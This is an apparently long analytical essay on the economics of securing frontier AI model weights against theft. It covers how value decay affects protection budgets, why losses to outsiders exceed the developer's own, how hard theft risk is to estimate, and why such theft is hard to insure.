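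In terms of the contest model, the two sides disagree about how much attack a dollar of defense can offset. If it offsets ten dollars, a state that values the model at $50 billion behaves like one that values it at $5 billion. The developer would then spend $1.25 billion and have an even chance of keeping the weights, and a planner who committed first could end the attempts by spending $5 billion. If a dollar of attack instead offsets ten dollars of defense, the developer would spend $49 million and lose the weights 99 percent of the time. Brundage's case for concentrating on weights is in effect that a dollar of defense offsets much more attack there than it does for a company's other secrets. That seems plausible for outsiders who have to get terabytes through a low-bandwidth connection, but less so for a trusted employee or a tampered chip.

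Brundage's target also rises as training gets more expensive. He expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet before long, and took this as a reason to protect the results. But a state that would save $10 billion by stealing a model can justify spending far more on the theft than one that would save $1 billion, so defenses that deter it from stealing today's model may not deter it from stealing the next. He wants well-funded teams to test the defenses by repeatedly trying to break in. Such tests are the most direct evidence available on the exchange rate, although a team's failure with $10 million doesn't show what a state could do with $1 billion.

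## Is it worth protecting a model that will soon be overtaken?

A model that is the world's best when it is stolen may be ordinary within a year. The calculations so far use a loss of $5 billion no matter when the theft happens. If the loss shrinks as the model ages, the developer has less reason to pay for protection, but outsiders' losses may not shrink at the same rate.

### Expected loss when value decays

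Let h be the theft rate, the chance per unit of time that someone steals the model if nobody has done so yet. The invented example's 30 percent chance over a year gives h = −ln(0.7), or about 0.357 per year. Let d be the decay rate, the rate at which the loss from a theft shrinks. If the loss halves every four months, d is ln(2) divided by a third of a year, or about 2.08 per year.

The probability that the model is still safe at time t is e^(−ht), and a theft at that moment costs L · e^(−dt), where L is now the loss from a theft on release day. Multiplying both by the theft rate and adding up over all future moments gives

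∫ h · e^(−ht) · L · e^(−dt) dt = L · h/(h + d).

The formula counts only the first theft. If the model lost all its value at a random moment instead of gradually, h/(h + d) would also be the chance that it is stolen before then.

The developer's expected loss over the model's whole life is about $0.73 billion with a four-month half-life and about $1.7 billion with a twelve-month half-life. The second figure is higher than the $1.5 billion in the earlier example because it includes thefts after the first year.

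Decay also changes when protection is worth most. In the four-month case, about 56 percent of the expected loss occurs in the first four months after release, compared with 30 percent in the twelve-month case. A measure that cuts the theft rate by a tenth for one month prevents about nine times as much loss in the first month as in the twelfth. A developer with a limited budget should therefore concentrate protection just before and after release.

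### How fast does a model lose its value?

The half-life of a model's commercial value is hard to observe. The nearest public measure is the time until anyone can download an equally capable model. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one capability index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since 2023.

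These figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it only got as far as a Claude model almost seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October for the next version,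 GLM-5.3.

Neither estimate guarantees that open models will keep up. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether they will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 jointly, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

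A four-month lag before a free equivalent appears doesn't mean that a model's commercial value has a half-life of four months. The model might lose most of that value on the day the equivalent appears, or customers might stay because they trust the developer's service.

Prices are a better guide to what a thief could earn from a stolen model. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost 28 cents. For Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months apart, the costs were $15.17 and $6.12. Anyone selling stolen Opus weights would soon have had to compete with the open models' prices. But these are advertised prices for tasks the open models could do reliably, so they don't show what happens to the price of the hardest work.

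Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale, offers indirect evidence of how quickly models are overtaken. In it, Anthropic said that its September model Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing also mentions five-year leases on equipment for Google's AI chips, but these don't show how long a model's weights stay useful. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

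Being overtaken doesn't immediately ruin a developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks Anthropic's models fell behind its rivals' in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent that quarter, which he considered slow for the company. But that figure covers the whole company, and sales of a single old model could have fallen steeply.

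Rebuilding an old model also gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, even without cheaper chips, a thief who steals a two-year-old model would save only about an eighth of the computing power originally used to train it.

A four-month half-life is therefore plausible, but at the short end of what the evidence supports. The half-life also depends on how easily rivals can copy a model. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, although researchers would expect a gap of about 13 months from computing power alone. It attributes much of the difference to distillation. If developers stopped distillation and the half-life rose from 6.5 to 13 months, the expected loss from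 theft in the example would rise from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion.

### When the danger outlasts the profit

Customers compare a model with the best one on sale, so its commercial value falls as soon as something better appears. The danger to other people if the model is stolen falls more slowly. A stolen model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's software can still find them after a better model goes on sale, and the thief may still need it because the better model's developer can refuse requests to attack hospitals. Some harm also lasts after the model is out of date, for example if a state has used it to design a weapon.

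If the loss to outsiders starts at $20 billion and halves every 24 months, while the developer's loss still halves every four months, the expected loss to outsiders is about $10 billion. A theft on release day would cost outsiders four times as much as it would cost the developer, but over the model's life their expected loss is about 14 times the developer's.

Suppose a single payment of z million dollars divides the theft rate by 1 + 0.01z for the rest of the model's life. The developer would then spend $176 million. The table shows how much a planner would spend, depending on how long the danger lasts.

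| Half-life of outsiders' loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Multiple of the developer's | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $2.9 billion | 4 | $538 million |
| 7 months | $4.6 billion | 6 | $700 million |
| 12 months | $6.8 billion | 9 | $907 million |
| 24 months | $10.1 billion | 14 | $1,265 million |

If the developer's loss also had a half-life of 24 months, the developer would spend $514 million and the planner $1,401 million. The model's rapid loss of commercial value therefore cuts the developer's spending by about two thirds but the planner's by only a tenth. A developer acts in its own interest when it relaxes security on a model that is no longer profitable, but much of the danger may remain.

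The size of the gap depends on when criminals can get something equally dangerous elsewhere. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the theft adds little harm, because criminals can use the open model instead. AISI found that safeguards on open-weight models hardly hindered its tests. For hacking, the second row of the table may therefore be closer to the truth than the last. The last row fits better if open models don't catch up in some dangerous skill, or if the thief is a state that gains a lasting military lead.

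### Unreleased models are worth the most

AI companies usually test and refine a model internally for months before selling it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue that a state can stay close behind by waiting for releases, but has to steal models before they are released if it wants to catch up. At the time, OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and the company didn't plan to release it for months.

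In the invented example, suppose the finished model stays inside the company for four months before release, and a theft during that time costs the full $5 billion. This adds $0.56 billion to the expected loss. The expected loss from theft after release falls slightly, to $0.65 billion, since a thief may already have taken the model. Almost half of the total expected loss comes before release, and about three quarters comes in the eight months around release.

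An early theft could be more harmful because the damage might grow over time instead of fading. A developer may keep its best model for its own researchers because selling it would help competitors do research too, and a thief could use such a model to build the next one. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, adds that a state could use a stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips, and so get around export controls.

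An unreleased model should be easier to isolate, because it doesn't have to serve millions of customers. But researchers need access to it, because they constantly change and test it. Companies have also made mistakes with internal models. Delaney and Acharya describe how an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models in July 2025.

### A developer always has a newer model

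Decay matters less to a developer's yearly budget than looking at one model at a time suggests. Suppose the developer releases an equally valuable successor every four months, and a thief who strikes at a random moment always takes the newest model on sale. With a four-month half-life, that model has lost only 28 percent of its value on average. At a 30 percent chance of one theft a year, the expected loss is $1.08 billion a year, compared with $1.5 billion without decay. If the thief can reach the unreleased successor, the expected loss rises back to $1.5 billion.

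If no other measure works, the developer should spend $1.2 billion a year on the isolated facility when it would protect unreleased models from theft as well as those already on sale, but not when it would protect only those on sale.

Much of what a developer buys to secure one model also protects the next. A secure building that lasts five years would hold 15 generations of models at this pace, and vetted staff don't need vetting from scratch for each release. Charging the whole cost to the current model would make almost any large investment look wasteful. The developer should compare the cost of the building with the losses it prevents over all the models it will hold, though attackers will also have five years to study its defenses.

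### Know-how can outlast the weights

A thief may gain more from stealing the methods behind a model than from stealing its weights. Weights are a finished product, but a better training method can improve every later model until rivals discover something similar. Suppose that in the invented example, theft of the methods would cost the developer $2 billion on release day, and that this loss halves every 24 months. At the same theft rate, the expected loss is $1.01 billion, compared with $0.73 billion for the weights, even though the weights are worth two and a half times as much on release day.

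Even so, the developer should not necessarily spend more on protecting its methods, because the decision depends on how much loss the next dollar would prevent. Methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which they can leak. The experts they consulted considered threats involving people and sloppy procedures highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from lone hobbyists upward. Cheap measures, such as limiting who knows the whole design, are probably worth taking. It is much less clear that a company should restrict its researchers' travel to protect an idea that a competitor may publish next year.

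A developer that wants to keep its methods secret must also protect its model weights, because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The theft of an old model may therefore do damage even when nobody wants to run it anymore.

### Is it better to wait?

A developer that isn't sure how serious the threat is can put off an expensive investment until it knows more. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn made this argument about security spending in general in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003). The option to delay has value because the firm may learn that it doesn't need the investment.

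As another invented example, suppose a facility has a one-time cost of $1 billion and lasts until the end of a five-year period. There is a 40 percent chance that a capable state is trying to steal the developer's models. If so, the facility saves the developer $0.6 billion a year, and otherwise it saves nothing. Building now is worth 0.4 × $3 billion − $1 billion = $0.2 billion. If the developer will know the truth in a year, it can wait and build only if the threat is real, which is worth 0.4 × ($2.4 billion − $1 billion) = $0.56 billion. Waiting is better even though building now would be profitable, because there is a 60 percent chance that the developer never has to spend the $1 billion.

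The argument depends on the developer learning something during the year. If a spy copies the weights undetected, the developer learns nothing. Without new information, building a year later has a slightly negative value, so the developer should build now. If the developer learns by discovering a theft, it is too late to protect that model.

Waiting also costs outsiders money that the developer doesn't count. If outsiders lose four times as much as the developer in the first year, a year's delay has an expected total cost of $1.2 billion and saves only $0.6 billion in unnecessary building. Building at once would then be better for society, even though the developer would rather wait.

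Delaney and Acharya point out that by the time a breach or a new law prompts companies to invest, it may be too late, because good security takes a long time to build. If a secure facility takes two years to build, a model whose value halves every four months will lose more than 98 percent of its value before the facility opens. So the developer has to decide now how to protect models it hasn't trained yet.

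The developer can still avoid committing the full amount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need the highest levels of protection to plan the slow parts now, such as buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. In the example, if $50 million of preparation let the facility open a year sooner once the threat proved real, it would save the developer an expected $240 million.

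## How well can the probabilities and losses be estimated?

Every calculation so far depends on four inputs: the baseline probability of theft, the developer's loss, everyone else's loss, and how much a dollar of security spending lowers the probability. A real developer has to estimate each of them from little evidence.

### Counting thefts

The probability is hard to estimate from past thefts because very few are publicly known. In the October 2026 letters that Alper reported on, Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defenses. None of the companies responded immediately. In April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) had released similar letters, which also asked nine companies whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models.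 If members of Congress have to ask the companies, there is probably no official count, or none that they can see. The government may know more than it publishes, since the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a theft. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Latta, the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview wasn't weight theft. A developer estimating its own risk should still learn from such near misses.

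The count of thefts is too low because some go undetected. It is least reliable for thefts by states, because an intelligence agency can use stolen weights quietly, whereas a thief who publishes them or sells access reveals the theft.

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety unless we know what share of thefts become public. Suppose five developers go three years without a known theft. If each had a 30 percent chance of a theft each year and every theft became public, the chance of this record would be only 0.5 percent, so the record would nearly rule out that probability. But if only one theft in ten became public, the chance would be 63 percent.

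Ordinary cyber incidents can take a long time to discover. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) studied a commercial database of more than 100,000 incidents, which went unnoticed for an average of 182 days and a median of 33. They then took a median of almost a year and a half to enter the database, so it undercounts incidents from recent years. After correcting for this delay, the paper found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades. In its model, a firm that relies on delayed data underestimates its risk and spends too little on protection. In the invented example, a developer that believed the probability was 15 percent instead of 30 would spend $174 million instead of $287 million.

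Other companies' experience doesn't give a usable rate either. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical firm's chance of a significant incident within a year at 9.3 percent, up from 2.5 percent in 2008. Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed a government survey in which 46 percent of Israeli firms had dealt with an attack in the previous year, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. That figure is higher partly because it includes failed attempts. Neither figure measures the risk to one particular file that well-funded intelligence agencies want.

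### What a theft would cost

Most recorded cyber losses are tiny compared with the hypothetical $5 billion loss. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarizes Sasha Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents. A typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly its annual information security budget, and most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue. In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, Schneier concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

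Losses at the top of the range are much larger. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined the 100 largest incidents of the previous five years, which cost $18 billion in total, an average of $180 million each. The invented private loss is 28 times that average, and the invented external loss is larger than all 100 combined.

Most of these studies measure a different kind of loss, so they don't show that the invented figures are too high. Romanosky counted costs such as investigating the breach, notifying customers and dealing with lawsuits. These matter less to a frontier developer than losing its lead, and estimates are much higher when they include losses of that kind. eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* contrasts Romanosky's $200,000 with a Deloitte figure of $150 million, which also covers lost customers, intellectual property and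 brand value.

Only about 5 to 10 percent of the incidents that Eling and colleagues studied have a known financial loss. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* warns that nobody can be sure public databases like theirs are complete or representative. Researchers also disagree about whether losses per incident have grown. The Cyentia Institute reports that the median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million in about 15 years, while Eling and colleagues, using an earlier version of much the same database, found no significant overall increase in severity.

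*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) separates "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks" and models losses above a threshold separately. The theft of a frontier model belongs with the extreme risks, for which there are the fewest cases. *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), an earlier stage of the work, found only 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 recorded operational losses.

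Share prices might reflect the loss of a lead, because investors care about future profits. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites a study which found that prices fell systematically after a cyber incident only when it involved confidential information. But this method only works if someone discovers and announces the theft. At a company the size of Google, other news could also hide the effect of losing one model.

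The external loss is even harder to estimate. Loss databases record what the victim company paid, so harm to outsiders appears in them only as compensation or fines. The amount of data taken is not a usable proxy, since *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found no distinct pattern linking the number of affected records to the size of the loss. Researchers could learn about the harm from older capabilities by studying open-weight models, which anyone can already misuse. But open models trail the frontier, so this evidence would be least informative about frontier models, which matter most.

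### What a dollar of security buys

Better security is associated with fewer compromises once researchers account for how exposed firms are and how much of a threat they face. Woods and Böhme explain in *SoK* that simple comparisons mislead because they ignore these differences. Such comparisons often show more incidents at firms that spend more on security, partly because many firms buy it only after an attack.

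Gandal and colleagues dealt with this by using guidance the Israeli government issued in June 2017, at least two years before the incidents in the survey. Firms that said they had fully implemented it used an average of 15.8 of 20 listed security measures, compared with 14.7 for firms that knew of it but hadn't fully implemented it. Of the first group, 42 percent had an incident, compared with 49 percent of the second. The researchers treated the guidance as an outside push toward more security (economists call this an instrumental variable) and adjusted for factors such as firm size and industry. They estimated that six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, cut the probability of an incident from 80 to 42 percent for the riskiest firms.

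That is the best evidence here that precautions work, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A firm that follows more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in other ways too, and some of the benefit may come from that other care. The estimate also varies with the method. An earlier version, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), estimated that four measures cut the probability from 69 to 21 percent.

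A security measure's record against ordinary criminals is a poor guide to how well it would work against a state. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security measures. At Microsoft, requiring a second login step reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 measures across whole organizations, this step had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. Uneven implementation may explain part of the difference, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. In a Google study, device-based login checks stopped 94 percent of phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted ones.

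None of these results shows the effect of each dollar spent on security. The studies count security measures, but a developer that already has the basic ones needs to know what the next $100 million would achieve.

### Which mistake costs the most

The table shows how much this uncertainty matters as each input of the invented example is changed on its own, using the first curve. The last column shows what society loses each year if the developer spends the original social optimum of $766 million when a different amount would have been best.

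| What turns out to be true | Private optimum | Social optimum | Yearly cost of spending $766 million anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $287 million | $766 million | None |
| A dollar is ten times less effective | $225 million | $1,739 million | $536 million |
| A dollar is ten times more effective | $112 million | $264 million | $325 million |
| Baseline probability is 3 percent | $22 million | $174 million | $405 million |
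| Developer's loss is $50 billion | $1,125 million | $1,349 million | $393 million |
| External loss is $2 billion | $287 million | $358 million | $192 million |
| External loss is $200 billion | $287 million | $2,380 million | $3,008 million |

The private optimum falls whether a dollar of security spending turns out to be more effective or less. If security works very well, the developer needs less of it, and if it works badly, much of it isn't worth buying. The size of a budget is therefore a poor measure of how safe a model is from theft. The budget of $225 million leaves a 24 percent chance of theft, while the budget of $287 million leaves less than 8 percent.

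For the planner, underestimating the external loss is by far the most expensive mistake in the table, and the external loss is also the input with the least evidence behind it. A tenfold error in effectiveness can move the social optimum about as far, but it costs less. Overestimating the external loss tenfold also costs much less than underestimating it tenfold, so a planner who is unsure should lean toward spending more. For the developer, which ignores losses to outsiders, the most expensive mistake would be to underestimate its own loss.

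Some decisions don't need precise inputs. If the only effective protection is an isolated facility that costs $2 billion a year and ends the risk, building it is worthwhile for society once the external loss exceeds about $1.7 billion. A planner doesn't have to know whether that loss is $20 billion or $200 billion. The baseline probability still matters, because at 3 percent the threshold would be about $62 billion.

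### When the average is no guide

A planner who thinks the external loss is equally likely to be $2 billion, $20 billion or $200 billion should use the average, $74 billion, which puts the social optimum at $1.4 billion. The worst case accounts for 90 percent of that average, so the budget depends mostly on a guess about the least understood outcome. If the worst case were $2 trillion, the average would rise to $674 billion and the social optimum to $4.4 billion, although the middle estimate would still be $20 billion.

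Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses account for much of the average. The tail index measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At an index of 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute as much to the average as those between $1 billion and $10 billion. The same holds for each tenfold range above that, so the average is infinite unless there is a maximum possible loss. At an index below 1, each range contributes more than the one below it.

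For most kinds of incident, Eling and colleagues estimated an index below 1. For financial losses from malicious incidents in their main database, the estimate was 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.17, so the average loss could be finite or infinite. The evidence is clearer for the number of records affected. Heavy tails aren't unique to cyber risk, and Woods and Böhme concluded that cyber harms aren't exceptional, even in their extremes.

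A developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its average loss is finite. Losses to outsiders also have a limit, but it is far higher, and no one can tell from past incidents where it lies. The average of recorded losses can look stable for years and then jump after a single disaster, so it is a poor basis for a budget or an insurance premium.

### Setting a limit on the probability

A developer or government could set the highest probability of theft it will tolerate and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, instead of estimating the loss. This makes sense if people can't agree on how bad a theft would be but agree that it would be intolerable.

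Choosing a limit still implies a judgment about the size of the loss. For each limit, the table shows the cost of meeting it on the first curve and the total loss at which a planner weighing costs against benefits would choose it.

| Highest tolerable probability per year | Security spending | Total loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $0.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 percent | $2.9 billion | $300 billion |
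| 0.1 percent | $29.9 billion | $30 trillion |

A government that limits the risk of theft to 0.1 percent is acting as if a theft would cost $30 trillion. It might believe that about a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not about most models. The limit should therefore depend on what the model can do and how many developers have such a model. If five developers each face an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is almost 5 percent.

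Checking whether a developer meets the limit is difficult. Even if every theft were discovered, it would take about 300 developer-years without a theft to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly probability is below 1 percent. RAND's security levels avoid part of this problem, since a developer that claims to meet SL3 can give a hired team of ten people $1 million and several months to break in. The same test for SL5 would take 1,000 people several years, so nobody can run it.

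## Can the loss be insured?

A developer that can't afford a $5 billion loss might buy insurance as well as security. Insurance pays the victim after a loss, with money collected from everyone who bought a policy. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished it from self-protection and self-insurance. Self-protection, which includes the kind of security discussed so far, lowers the probability of a loss. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, for example by having a better model ready to replace the stolen one. They found that insurance tends to replace self-insurance, but can either reduce or increase self-protection, depending on whether the premium falls when the buyer takes more care.

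### What a policy does to security spending

Suppose an insurer covers the developer's whole $5 billion loss and charges a premium that doesn't depend on security. The developer then gains nothing from preventing a theft, so it does best to spend nothing extra on security. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The probability of theft stays at 30 percent, and the insurer has to charge at least $1.5 billion a year to break even. Without insurance, security and the remaining expected loss would have cost the developer only $675 million. Outsiders' expected loss also rises, from about $1.5 billion to $6 billion.

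If the insurer can observe the developer's security and charges exactly the expected loss that remains, the developer still spends $287 million on security, as it would without insurance. Each dollar of security lowers the premium by as much as it would have lowered the developer's own expected loss. The full $287 million cuts the premium from $1.5 billion at baseline security to $387 million. The developer then pays a fixed premium instead of bearing a 7.7 percent chance of losing $5 billion.

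The insurance makes outsiders no safer, because the policy doesn't cover their losses and the premium doesn't reflect them. If the policy also covered $5 billion of damages that a court could order the developer to pay, the developer would spend $448 million on security. But the liability would create the extra incentive, and the premium would only pass it on to the developer.

If the premium fell by just 50 cents for each dollar of expected loss that security prevented, the developer would spend $174 million on security. Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price, see only part of what a company does, so insurers usually leave some of the loss with the buyer. The table shows how much that helps when the premium is flat.

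| Part of the $5 billion loss covered | Developer's security spending | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $287 million | 7.7% |
| $50 million | $285 million | 7.8% |
| $1 billion | $246 million | 8.7% |
| $4 billion | $73 million | 17.3% |
| All of it | $0 | 30% |

A small policy does almost no damage to the developer's incentives, but it doesn't protect the developer much either.

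### The six tests

Insurers can't sell cover for every risk at a price that buyers will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a classic 1982 list of criteria for insurability into six. The loss should be random, insurers should be able to assess its probability and size, and one buyer's loss should be independent of another's. The largest possible loss should be limited, the premium should suit both sides, and there should be no moral hazard. In the paper's assessment, hallucination (an AI model stating false things as fact) meets all six criteria. The paper doesn't assess the theft of model weights, which does much worse on them.

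A theft is random in the sense that the developer doesn't choose it, and insurers already cover burglary, which is also deliberate. But a spy agency picks its target for its value and adapts to the defenses, so the risk can change within the policy year even if the developer changes nothing. Late discovery is also a problem. Policies for professional errors usually cover claims made during the policy period, and some exclude conduct before a set date, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If a theft is discovered after three years, the lapse that allowed it may fall before that date.

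The probability is hard to assess, for the reasons in the previous section. If an insurer can only narrow the baseline risk to between 3 and 30 percent, the break-even premium for full cover could be anywhere from $150 million to $1.5 billion. More claims data may not help much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes too fast for models based on past losses, and that underwriters should instead rely on tests of current systems, much as cyber insurers use penetration tests. For weight theft, such a test would show whether a hired team can break in, but not how often a state will try.

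The losses are not independent, for two reasons. Developers share suppliers, so one flaw could expose several of them, and a single stolen model could harm thousands of businesses at once. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss describe the second problem for automated attacks in general. They cite a July report by the security firm Sysdig on what it believes was the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. The agent got in through unchanged credentials and a flaw for which a patch already existed. A machine can repeat such an attack with little effort on every company with the same weakness.

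Even if thefts were fully independent, the risk would be hard to pool because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose an insurer covers five of them for $5 billion each, and each has a 7.7 percent chance of a theft in a given year. The insurer collects $1.9 billion a year at break-even premiums. In about two years out of three it pays nothing, and in the third it pays at least $5 billion. It can't predict next year's claims nearly as closely as a home insurer with a million customers can.

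The insurer can always limit its loss by writing a maximum payment into the policy. That meets the fourth test for the insurer, but the developer or the people harmed must bear any loss above the maximum.

The premium also has to cover the return investors want on the capital backing the policy. If they want 10 percent a year for putting $5 billion at risk, and no other policies share that capital, the premium rises from $387 million to almost $900 million. A cautious company might still pay that much. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Zvi, and a company that rich could absorb the loss itself for less. Smaller developers have more reason to buy insurance, though they would find the premium harder to afford.

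Whether the loss passes the final test, moral hazard, depends on how well the insurer can inspect the developer. Underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results and records of human oversight, according to Help Net Security. Halbreich warns that the answers can become warranties, which the insurer can later use to reject a claim. This gives the developer a reason to answer honestly, but it also makes a payout less certain.

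### Spies and secrets

Insurers have long refused to pay for war damage, and it can be unclear whether state hacking counts as war. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck's insurers cited war exclusions and refused to pay. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function.

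A quiet theft of weights might not be severe enough to trigger that minimum exclusion, but an insurer can write a broader one. Either way, whether the insurer pays may depend on who stole the weights, which the developer often can't prove.

Suppose states account for 20 of the 30 percentage points of risk in the invented example. A policy that excluded attacks by states would cover only a third of the developer's expected loss. The insurer would also give discounts only for measures that stop criminals and insiders, but outsiders most need the developer to spend more on stopping states, where its spending falls furthest short.

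The value of the stolen secret is also hard to insure. Cyber policies typically pay for investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and income lost while systems are down, but they commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. That value is harder to establish than the cost of rebuilding after a fire, because a developer whose weights are stolen still has its model. It loses the extra profit it would have made if nobody else had the model, and the developer and insurer could argue for years about that amount.

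The insurer and the developer could agree on a sum in advance. But if the model's commercial value halves every four months, a theft one year after release costs the developer $625 million. A policy that still paid the original $5 billion would leave the developer $4.4 billion better off if someone stole the model. The agreed sum would therefore have to fall as the model aged, and the insurer would have to guess how fast.

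### What insurers sell in late 2026

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which risks the market covers. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. The possible codes were affirmed cover, exclusion, no public position, and "silent" cover, meaning that an older policy might or might not pay because nobody had AI in mind when writing it.

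| Position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

These figures overstate how common cover is, and Leung and colleagues call them an upper bound, because the coders counted a threat as covered if the marketing material named it. Some of the same researchers later compared the cover with 3,054 reported incidents and found little relation between the two. Seven products explicitly covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although the incident records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

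The catalog has no entry for the theft of weights. The closest is "model extraction", which usually means something like distillation. Six products explicitly cover it and two exclude it. But an insurer can advertise this cover and pay only for the investigation and the lawyers, so these counts are little help in judging whether any insurer would compensate a developer for losing its lead.

The limits are also tiny compared with the losses. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. That is 1 percent of the developer's loss in the invented example, and the policy covers a different risk. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover,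 but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in overstating demand.

Ordinary business policies are becoming less generous. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number as records in force. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. AIG, for instance, told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

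General liability policies wouldn't pay for a developer's lost lead even without the exclusions. The exclusions matter more for harm to outsiders, because some apply to any injury "arising out of" AI-generated output. If a thief used a stolen model to damage a hospital's equipment and the hospital sued the developer, the developer's insurer might cite such an exclusion and refuse to pay.

Anthropic told investors much the same in its October filing. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack sufficient capacity or expertise, according to the National Law Review. It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies fill such filings with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't an estimate of the market, but it matches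 what insurers and brokers say. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, aicentral reports, but not thousands of claims from the failure of one widely used model.

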